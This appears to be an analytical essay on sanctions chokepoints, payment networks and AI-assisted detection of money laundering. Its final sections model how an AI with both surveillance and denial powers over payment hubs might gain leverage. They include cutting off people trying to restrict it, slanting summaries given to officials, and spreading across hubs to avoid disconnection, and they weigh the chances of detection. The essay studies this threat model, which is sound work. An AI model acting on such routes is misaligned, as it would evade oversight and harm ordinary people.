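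They then deleted the manager with the most clients from each network, followed by the next two, and measured the damage after each deletion. One of their measures, redundancy, counts how many pairs of members can still reach each other through some chain of links:

$$R = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{\sum_b N_b(N_b-1)}$$

Here $N_b$ is the size of each connected group before the deletion, and $n_a$ is the size of each group after it. If one group of 100 splits into two groups of 50, $R$ falls from 1 to about 0.49, even though nobody has left.

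The Russian and mainland Chinese networks collapsed after one or two deletions, while the American and Hong Kong ones hardly changed. Chang and colleagues think this is because rich people in autocracies trust fewer advisers. They recommend sanctioning the managers as well as the oligarchs, or even instead of them. They argue that the firms that file the paperwork for offshore companies are easy to replace, but a trusted manager with expertise in several countries' laws is not.

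Of 41 Russian oligarchs sanctioned by 1 March 2022, 26 appeared in the leaks. Six had used Markom Management, a small London firm that few people outside the business would have thought to investigate.

### Why the simulation doesn't settle the matter

The simulation deletes managers permanently, but an actual oligarch who loses his manager will look for another, and the study doesn't estimate how long that takes. Its argument that trust is hard to replace is plausible, but it comes from interviews and other qualitative research, and the simulated deletions don't test it.

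The leaks are also incomplete, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The average client in their data has 1.036 managers, so nearly everyone seems to rely on just one. An oligarch with a second manager at a firm whose records never leaked would look more vulnerable than he was, so missing data could account for some of the apparent fragility.

If the aim is to stop money moving, I would worry even more about what the measures count. Redundancy describes whether clients are connected to one another, but an oligarch with one competent manager can hide a yacht without any connection to other oligarchs.

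Sanctioning a manager can hurt uninvolved clients too. The six sanctioned oligarchs made up less than 2 per cent of Markom's 369 clients in the leaks. A narrower option is to forbid managers to serve particular people. The United States banned some offshore services to Russian oligarchs in June 2022, and the EU and UK soon did something similar. Chang and colleagues hoped these bans would produce data to test their claim, but their study includes no results from the bans.

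### Narrower cuts and the next route

An authority that knows who is innocent can spare them only if it can act against the others separately. British officials could release one Danish importer's lard and seize another's, but FinCEN's ban on Bank of Dandong affected all the bank's customers, regardless of what FinCEN knew about them.

Watching a bank can also replace cutting it off. If the bank promises to drop its suspect customers, as the Irving Bank did in 1915, the authority can check that it keeps its promise.

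After a cut-off, records can show where the business went and whether that trade falls after a warning, as India's electronics shipments to Russia did in 2024. The records only help if officials can keep up, which was hard with the crypto exchange Garantex because it changed its wallet addresses every day.

### When targets leave the hub

Farrell and Newman expect states that fear a cut-off to look for ways around the hub. They argue that users stay only while leaving would be worse for them, and that the biggest danger to American power would be allies leaving, because European countries control important hubs or could build their own. They add that Washington's decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers apparently made Beijing rethink its dependence on foreign chips.

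In payments, China's main alternative is the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, which opened in 2015 and handles only yuan. Chorzempa told a US congressional commission that CIPS settles payments as well as carrying messages (*Testimony of Martin Chorzempa*, 2026). CIPS still depends partly on SWIFT, because most foreign banks use SWIFT to contact a direct participant, a bank with its own connection to CIPS. Direct participants can message each other without SWIFT, and their number rose from 79 in January 2023 to 194 in April 2026.

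In *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, Steil cites an estimate that 80 per cent of CIPS payments in 2022 came with a SWIFT message, and concludes that large volumes have since moved off SWIFT. This shift would explain why the yuan's share of SWIFT payments fell from 4.7 per cent in 2024 to about 3 per cent while CIPS kept most of its growth.

CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan, or about $27 trillion, in the first ten months of 2026, according to a Bloomberg count in Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán*. That already exceeds the 180.2 trillion yuan that The Business Times' *China’s plan to make yuan a global currency enters faster phase* gives for all of 2025. Growth slowed from 43 per cent in 2024 to 3 per cent in 2025. During the Iran war, daily traffic averaged 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026, then fell to 674 billion in May, according to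 FXC Intelligence (2026).

Much cross-border use of the yuan has nothing to do with avoiding sanctions. Goldman Sachs found that bond investment makes up 46 per cent of cross-border yuan transactions, according to 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026).

### The dollar has kept its share so far

The dollar remains far ahead of the yuan on every available measure. The trade finance figures below come from Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026), the payment figures from FXC Intelligence, and the currency trading figures from Chorzempa.

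| Measure | Dollar | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on SWIFT by value, June 2026 | 51% | under 3% |
| Trade finance on SWIFT by value, mid-2026 | 82.5% | 7% |
| Currency trades with this currency on one side, April 2025 | 89% | 8.5% |

SWIFT's figures leave out payments that have moved to other systems. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the yuan at 6 to 7 per cent of global payments once CIPS and banks' internal networks are included. Pan has an interest in reporting a high number, and some transfers inside a bank's own network may never have used SWIFT. The currency trading figures avoid this problem because they come from a survey by the Bank for International Settlements. The dollar's share of trading was 87 per cent in 2013 and has risen slightly since, through more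 than a decade of heavy sanctions. The yuan gained share from currencies other than the dollar.

Chorzempa notes that even in China's own trade, 72 per cent was in currencies other than the yuan in the first half of 2025. Exporters want money they can spend anywhere, and China's limits on moving capital abroad make the yuan less attractive. mBridge, a platform for payments in central banks' digital currencies that China effectively leads, had handled 387 billion yuan in total by November 2025, about as much as CIPS handles in half a day.

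But a hub can keep its share and still lose the payments that sanctions officials most want to see. Iran already settles its oil sales mainly in yuan. If a tiny part of world trade leaves the dollar and most of it is sanctioned oil, the dollar's share barely changes, but the hub's records become much less useful to those officials.

CIPS can also matter while it is still small. Standard Chartered's chief economist for Greater China told Bloomberg that the growing number of participants may be more important than the annual volume, because participants can switch payments to CIPS when they need to. A bank that has already joined would suffer less from losing access to SWIFT.

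A government may still be able to cut off a bank after it can no longer see the bank's payments. When one direct participant in CIPS pays another in yuan, the payment may leave no message at SWIFT and no record at a bank in New York. But if the paying bank also has a dollar account, Washington can still threaten to close that account. In 2024 many Chinese banks refused yuan payments from Russian firms because of this threat. The threat becomes less convincing as officials find it harder to tell which banks have ignored it.

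### What a listing gives away

When OFAC lists a front company, the owners learn that someone noticed it. If they had used three banks and only one handled the payments described in the press release, they can guess which bank to avoid. Vague press releases protect against this but also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the listing was fair.

FinCEN's advice to banks has the same drawback, because anyone can read it. Its 2026 alert told banks to look for large payments in round dollar amounts. A money launderer can avoid this check by sending $4,013,650 instead of $4 million. FinCEN also revealed that its study of Iran's front companies left out payments below $500,000.

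Governments are unlikely to disclose which routes they can no longer see, so it is hard to estimate how much intelligence they lose this way. FinCEN found that Iran's methods had barely changed by 2026, which suggests that the loss may be small, but its data may be missing the networks that did adapt.

On the internet, by comparison, the United States watched for years without using its position to cut foreigners off, and Farrell and Newman think it gained enormously from this. Users had little reason to leave until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, which caused an uproar abroad and led to some legal limits on surveillance at home. Similarly, SWIFT decided to keep messages sent within Europe on European servers after newspapers had exposed the Treasury's searches, and before it disconnected any Iranian bank. In both cases, surveillance alone caused trouble once people knew about it. A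 sanctions listing that visibly relies on payment records can also expose surveillance.

### When banks drop whole classes of customer

Banks often respond to the threat of penalties by refusing a whole class of customers instead of judging each one, which is called de-risking. A bank earns little from a small trading company in Dubai and could pay an enormous fine if the company turns out to be a front for Iran, so closing the account is usually the safe choice.

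Imagine a bank with 200 such customers, of which ten are fronts. If it drops all 200, it cuts off the ten, but 190 honest firms also lose their bank. FinCEN stops receiving reports about the ten, which may move to a bank that asks fewer questions and files no reports. Small Chinese banks took some Russian business in this way after the December 2023 threat to foreign banks.

The threat of being cut off produces surveillance only if a bank finds it cheaper to investigate a customer than to drop one. KuCoin's decision in October 2026 to refuse everyone in Russia and Belarus suggests that dropping customers is often cheaper.

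### Blocking a payment and changing a policy

A sanction can stop a payment without stopping the activity it paid for, and it can reduce the activity without changing a government's mind. The evidence is strongest that sanctions stop payments, weaker that they reduce the activity, and weakest that they change a government's mind. Tether's freezes clearly block transfers. Controls on chips raised Russia's costs and reduced its imports, but Russia was still at war in early 2026, when Steil described the threat of cut-offs as a way to push it to end the war.

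Hisano and colleagues noted in 2019 that most studies had measured the effect of sanctions on whole countries, and few had used data on individual firms. The study of 43 listed Bitcoin users found that about half stopped using their listed addresses, but this is weak evidence of whether they stopped trafficking drugs or hacking.

Chang and colleagues claim a "solid track record" for sanctions on intermediaries, but their main example comes from a Congressional Research Service report that credits sanctions with helping bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They quote the report's explanation that Iran could not access its foreign exchange held abroad. That sounds more like the effect of pressure on banks than of sanctions on private wealth managers.

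In the cases above, two governments made concessions after a financial cut-off, North Korea in 2007 and Iran in 2015. Both cut-offs targeted whole banks and required little knowledge of individual payments. Both governments also got something in return, so the cut-offs may have worked mainly as something to trade away. Two cases can't prove that precise targeting is useless for changing policy, but they don't suggest that it is necessary.

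### The case for broad sanctions

A broad ban needs little information. Officials don't have to identify a smuggler to stop selling his country a type of chip, and he can't escape the ban by registering a new company. The sharpest falls in trace came from two broad measures, the export bans on Russia in 2022 and the naval blockade of Iran in 2026.

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 importers, 50 buy for a weapons factory. Officials study the records and list 40 firms, 30 of which buy for the factory. Their targeting precision is 75 per cent, but they have missed 20 suppliers, which may be able to deliver everything the factory needs. A ban on all 1,000 importers would reach every supplier, but with a precision of only 5 per cent.

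A broad ban would also cut off the other 950 importers. Chang and colleagues point out that broad sanctions can deprive whole nations of grain, medicine and fuel. A broad ban also gives all 1,000 firms a reason to find another currency or supplier, whereas a list gives that reason mainly to the guilty firms and those that fear being listed next. Once the lawful trade has gone, officials have less ordinary business to compare suspicious payments with.

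Governments can reduce the harm sanctions do to surveillance by banning a class of goods and then licensing buyers who can show how they use them. The buyer, rather than the government, then has to produce the evidence. Honest importers who want a licence have a strong reason to hand over the kind of records that a smuggler evading a sanctions list would hide.

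## Whether an AI with both powers would gain far more than one with either

A government willing to ban a whole class of buyers doesn't need to know which of them are smugglers. Similarly, an AI system that could shut users out of a hub would gain from reading the hub's records only if it had some reason to be selective.

Let $V$ be the value of what an actor can achieve with a given set of powers. Watching and denying are complements if

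$$V(\text{both}) - V(\text{neither}) > [V(\text{watch}) - V(\text{neither})] + [V(\text{deny}) - V(\text{neither})]$$

The difference between the two sides is the extra gain from combining the powers. It can be negative, for instance if cut-offs drive away the users whose records were worth reading.

*Weaponized Interdependence* is about states and doesn't compare an AI that has both powers with one that has only one. The argument about AI has to combine Farrell and Newman's two effects, some arithmetic about choosing targets, and experiments on how well software reads payment data.

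### Cutting off 200 firms out of 10,000

Suppose 10,000 firms use a hub and 200 of them share a forbidden trade equally. The authority has enough staff and political backing to cut off 200 firms. If it picks at random, it will cut off four guilty firms on average, or 2 per cent of the trade. If the hub's records let it choose with 80 per cent accuracy, it will cut off 160.

| What the authority does | Forbidden trade stopped | Innocent firms cut off |
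|---|---|---|
| Watches only | 0% | 0 |
| Cuts off 200 firms blindly | 2% | 196 |
| Cuts off 200 firms with 80% accuracy | 80% | 40 |
| Cuts off all 10,000 | 100% | 9,800 |

Together the powers stop 80 per cent, and separately they stop 0 and 2 per cent, so the bonus is 78 percentage points. But an authority that can cut off everyone and doesn't care about innocent firms gets no bonus. Replacing the targeted list with a total ban stops 40 more guilty firms and cuts off 9,760 more innocent ones, or 244 for each extra guilty firm. Most governments would think that too many in peacetime, though perhaps not in a war.

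An AI would gain much more from combining surveillance with the power to cut off access only if it can cut off a limited number of targets or has strong reasons to avoid harming bystanders. In sanctions work, the capacity to cut off targets is fairly limited. OFAC listed over 450 companies, ships and other targets in Iran's oil networks in 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, while Iran's banks have thousands of shell companies abroad.

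However, the example overstates the value of the hub's records, because no competent official would choose blindly without them. Officials can also use company registers, customs data that anyone can buy, and informants. If these sources alone gave 30 per cent accuracy, denial without the hub's records would stop 30 per cent of the trade, and the bonus would fall from 78 points to 50. Having both powers would then be less than three times as good as having denial alone, instead of forty times.

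Surveillance can also be useful without the power to deny, if the watcher can pass names to someone who has that power. Most of the published successes from the Treasury's SWIFT searches were arrests by foreign police. Trade is also rarely spread equally among firms. When a few firms carry most of it, as 166 companies did in FinCEN's Iranian data, a short sanctions list can work well, but the biggest firms are probably also the easiest to find without surveillance records.

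The bonus from holding both powers can be negative even with ordinary numbers. Suppose an authority values what it learns by watching as much as it would value stopping 90 per cent of the trade. It then starts cutting firms off, and so many others leave the hub that only a tenth of that intelligence remains. Together the powers are worth 89 (80 for the trade stopped plus 9 for the remaining intelligence), which is less than the 92 they were worth separately (90 for watching plus 2 for cutting firms off).

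### Listing faster than the target rebuilds

The table assumes that a firm stays out of business once the authority cuts it off. Front companies usually don't. Suppose the authority needs $d$ days to find and list a new front, and the owners need $r$ days to replace it. Each cycle lasts $d + r$ days, and the target is out of business for $r$ of them, so

$$\text{share of time out of business} = \frac{r}{d+r}$$

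| Days to list ($d$) | Days to rebuild ($r$) | Share of time out of business |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 17% |
| 10 | 60 | 86% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 300 | 5 | 2% |

At the slow pace in the first row, the targeted list in the earlier example would stop only about 13 per cent of the trade, because 80 per cent of the firms would be out of business 17 per cent of the time. If software cut the listing time to ten days, the list would stop about 69 per cent. Watching adds to denial in this second way because an authority that can't see the records has to wait for someone to report each new front.

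In the third row, the target automates too. The result depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $r$, so it stays the same if both sides become ten times faster. Against a target that rebuilds in five days, the authority would have to list each front within about 20 hours to get back to 86 per cent.

All these day counts are invented. In the U.S. Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027, the office that oversees OFAC reports that it released 99 per cent of listings on time and without errors in 2025. It doesn't say how many days a case takes, and a listing could presumably meet that standard and still name the wrong firm.

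Software would also shorten only part of the process. If reading records takes 200 of the 300 days, and lawyers and other departments take the remaining 100, cutting the reading to two days reduces $d$ only to 102. The target would then be out of business 37 per cent of the time, which is an improvement but far short of 86 per cent.

The target also has slow steps. An AI can write a company's website and invoices in minutes, but the company still has to wait for a bank to open its account. Some evidence suggests that evaders are trying to save time this way. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that American regulators have warned about AI tools, stolen identities and invented online personas in schemes to evade sanctions. The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) adds that AI-generated corporate documents can make it harder to tell who is behind a transaction.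 Neither source estimates how much time the tools save.

Faster cycles also produce more mistakes. If each round lists 200 names and a fifth are wrong, a 360-day cycle produces about 40 wrongful listings a year, while a 15-day cycle produces nearly 1,000 out of almost 5,000 listings. If the errors fell on different firms each time, the authority would cut off about a tenth of innocent firms every year.

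### How well software finds launderers in simulated payments

The 80 per cent accuracy in the example was also invented. Two experiments by the BIS Innovation Hub give some idea of what is realistic. (This BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, not the American export control bureau.) Both experiments used artificial payments, because researchers can rarely get real ones and nobody knows for certain which real customers are guilty.

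The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. It included two kinds of money laundering. In one, money spread from a single account through layers of others and then came together again, with each layer keeping a small cut. In the other, launderers split cash into sums too small for banks to have to report. It then tested what software could find using one institution's records, one country's records, and the combined records of all six countries.

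Fixed rules, which many banks use, caught at most 25 per cent of the launderers when each institution looked only at its own records. A graph neural network, a program that learns from the pattern of links between accounts, caught about 80 per cent when it had records from every country. Compared with the fixed rules, machine learning cut false alarms by about 40 per cent with one institution's records and about 75 per cent with a whole country's.

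The jump from 25 to 80 per cent reflects both better software and a wider view, so it overstates the benefit of giving one system a view of everything. Even with a single institution's records, machine learning caught more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, so perhaps half of the improvement came from each change. The simulation also made detection easier, because no payment had a missing field, every country used the same format, and the launderers never changed their methods. The BIS Innovation Hub itself concluded that real-world trials were essential.

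The wider view helped much less in *Project Hertha*, a study by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England published in 2025. Researchers simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions, and planted 2,000 laundering schemes. Each bank had full information about its own customers. The payment system had data on payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and a code for each account. In each test the software flagged the 1 per cent of accounts it rated riskiest.

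| Who was looking | Illicit accounts found | Found when the type of scheme was new |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks alone | 44% | 33% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 41% |

So a view of the whole network added five percentage points to what the banks could find on their own. The result probably differed from Aurora's partly because Hertha's banks knew much more about their customers than the payment system did. The network view helped most with complicated schemes that used many accounts at different banks, where it sometimes doubled accuracy.

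Illicit accounts made up 1 per cent of the training data. If they made up the same share of the test data, the software flagged about as many accounts as there were guilty ones, just as the authority in the earlier example cut off 200 firms to try to catch 200 guilty ones. The share of guilty accounts that the software found is then also the share of flagged accounts that were guilty, and roughly half of the flagged accounts were innocent. At Hertha's best accuracy, the authority's list would contain 98 guilty firms and 102 innocent ones.

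The payment system was far more accurate when it flagged fewer accounts. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest, 5 per cent of them were innocent. When it flagged enough to catch 51 per cent of the illicit accounts, 73 per cent of its flags were wrong. An authority that can make only a few cut-offs can therefore make them very precise, but it will leave most of the trade alone.

Software also needs confirmed examples to learn from. Without any, Hertha's payment system found 6 per cent of the illicit accounts instead of 39, and more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. An actor with both powers has another advantage here, because it can produce examples by investigating suspects and cutting them off. The Treasury learned much more about Banco Delta Asia's customers after it named the bank. But if the actor treats its own listings as proof of guilt, the software will learn to repeat the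 actor's mistakes.

Hertha left out business accounts, cross-border payments and comparisons with sanctions lists, so it provides little direct evidence about a shell company in Dubai. Both projects used programs that seem limited now. A newer model more than doubled the payment system's score on unfamiliar schemes, but the score was still low. Neither project tested a language model that could read invoices, company registers and news reports alongside the payments, as a human investigator would. Such a system might do much better, particularly if it could find out that a company's declared business didn't exist.

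### What the Treasury and banks use AI for

Agencies have reason to want this software because they receive more reports than their staff can read closely. Banks and other firms filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, almost 8 per cent more than in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. If FinCEN's 259 staff had done nothing but read them, each would have had to read more than 60 every working day. British clerks had a similar problem in 1915, when they matched cargo lists to telegrams by hand.

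FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* requests $6 million and four extra staff for fiscal year 2027 to expand the agency's use of AI and other analysis. The agency planned to release a tool called FinChat by June 2026 to answer staff questions about the bank reports almost at once. A second tool, due by September 2026, would let outside users search the written part of suspicious activity reports by meaning. An investigator could then find customers who gave strange explanations for large payments without guessing the words each bank had used.

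OFAC wants to replace its case management system. The Treasury argues in its budget document that the old system can't handle the workload, because the yearly number of new sanctions has grown more than elevenfold since 2001. Work on the replacement, STARS, began in April 2025, and the Treasury expects the full build to take three years. It says STARS will provide "AI-enabled workflows" and make targeting faster and more accurate, but it makes these claims in a request for money and gives no test results to support them.

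FinCEN reports results from one operation, in which it used "cutting edge technology" to pick out more than 100 money-services businesses near the Mexican border. It doesn't say whether the technology was AI. The operation led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the tax authority for examination, and over 50 letters about compliance. Officials apparently used the technology to choose which businesses to look at, then decided for themselves what to do about each one.

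Banks seem to divide the work in much the same way, though the public evidence is thin. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* explains that AI can flag unusual payments and help prepare reports faster, but that regulators expect bank staff to decide whether to file one.

### Why a bank would obey an AI's list

If an AI wrote OFAC's evidence files, the officials who signed the listings would still hold the power to make banks freeze money, and the United States government would get most of the benefit.

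An AI acting for itself would be in a much weaker position. Even if it had the same records and a perfect list of guilty firms, no bank would have a duty to act on that list. A bank that froze a customer's account without legal grounds could also expect a lawsuit. Access to a hub's records therefore doesn't give an AI the power to deny anyone use of the hub, just as the Treasury's access to SWIFT messages didn't allow it to stop a payment.

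The distinction becomes less clear if officials approve whatever the software recommends. At almost 5,000 listings a year, they would have to approve about 20 every working day. One official working alone would have less than half an hour for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to check the payments behind it. An AI adviser with aims of its own could then influence who gets cut off by choosing what to put in the summary. Officials could limit this by rebuilding a random sample of cases from the original records, but that would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

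De-risking could have a similar effect without any listing. If many banks bought the same screening software, a small company with a bad score might lose its accounts everywhere, even though no official had accused it of anything. The software's designer would have a sort of power to deny, but only while banks trusted the scores.

Companies are also starting to let AI agents make purchases and payments with little human involvement, as The Legal 500 notes. Such an agent can refuse to pay a supplier, but it does so on its owner's authority, which the owner can revoke.

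Legal review probably slows listings more than it improves their accuracy, because an AI could quickly assemble a file plausible enough to satisfy deferential American judges. Review after a listing can be slow too. OFAC removed 84 names from its list on 27 July 2026 (Willkie, *OFAC removes 84 parties from sanctions list as part of modernization initiative*, 2026). According to the U.S. Treasury, they included dead people, defunct companies and targets from more than 20 years earlier. Some entries had too little identifying information for banks to screen customers against them properly. The online portal that OFAC opened for removal requests that June should help, but an agency that uses AI to add names much faster than it removes them will accumulate more entries like these.

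### From stopping trade to getting one's way

Even a very precise sanctions list doesn't amount to a strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to prevail over opponents who resist. A government with an excellent AI adviser would probably catch many more front companies, but North Korea and Iran made concessions after whole banks were cut off, and those cut-offs required little information about front companies.

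A threat to halt an entire hub requires even less information. Anyone who could credibly threaten to stop all dollar payments for a week could make demands of almost every government without reading any payment records. Surveillance would still help check whether a government had kept its promises, but nearly all the leverage in blackmail on this scale comes from the power to cut off access, so combining the two powers would add little.

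The case for a large gain from combining the two powers is stronger if the AI wants to act quietly. Suppose it wanted to hinder a few dozen people who were trying to restrict it. Each mistaken cut-off would produce a complaint and perhaps an investigation, so the AI would have to use cut-offs sparingly and avoid hurting anyone else. Surveillance adds most under those conditions. This case is more worrying than that of the smugglers, because an AI's opponents may be ordinary people with one bank account and no practice at hiding.

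Yet quiet denial is hard to keep up, because people notice within days when their salary doesn't arrive, and they can borrow money or open another account. Mistakes would also be hard to avoid. In Hertha's simulation, about 123,000 of the 308 million transactions (0.04 per cent) were illicit. A system that caught all of them and wrongly stopped only one legitimate payment in a thousand would have stopped about 308,000 legitimate payments. A system pursuing a few dozen people would stop far fewer, but it would have to identify them just as accurately.

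### Retaliation, and a system inside many hubs

If people discovered that an AI was misusing a hub, the hub's owner could disconnect it, or police could seize the servers, as they did with Garantex in a single day. Governments could also take over the company that built the AI. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an opinion article from a think tank, argues that democracies will not accept private control of AI once it affects their military power or national security. The article discusses governments and AI companies rather than an AI acting for itself, but a government willing to take control from a friendly company would surely act against a hostile AI if it could.

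Few Americans or Europeans suffered when Garantex closed, but disconnecting the software that runs a major payment system could delay millions of wage and rent payments. Officials might tolerate a lot of suspicious behaviour before disconnecting it.

Other countries can also respond. For two decades the United States could use its hubs against others without much fear of the same treatment, but *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 article by Farrell and Newman, argues that other powers now have chokepoints of their own. If an AI made American sanctions far more effective, rivals would have more reason to use those chokepoints and to move payments to hubs like China's CIPS.

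A system embedded in many hubs would escape some of these limits. If a smuggler has four equally good ways to pay, each through a different hub, and the system can block only three, he will use the fourth. Gaining the ability to block the last one may therefore matter more than being able to block the first three. A system with access to all four hubs could also follow him from one to the next by combining records that each hub's staff see separately. Disconnecting the system from one hub would leave it running in the others.

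But being in more places gives more people a chance to notice. Suppose each hub's staff have a 5 per cent chance each year of discovering that the system is misbehaving. With 20 hubs, and if the discoveries are independent, the chance that at least one notices is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The staff who noticed could then warn the other 19 hubs. But the discoveries might not be independent. If every hub relied on the same company to test the system, a flaw that one test missed would probably get past all of them, and the chance of at least one hub noticing could be closer to 5 per cent than to 64.

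The hubs also answer to different governments, some of them rivals. China is unlikely to let an American AI system approve payments on CIPS, and the United States is unlikely to let a Chinese one run Fedwire. A system could more easily spread through banks and payment companies in friendly countries, which already buy software from the same suppliers. Regulators there could make the system easier to disconnect by requiring each hub to keep a backup from another developer that can take over its payments the same day.
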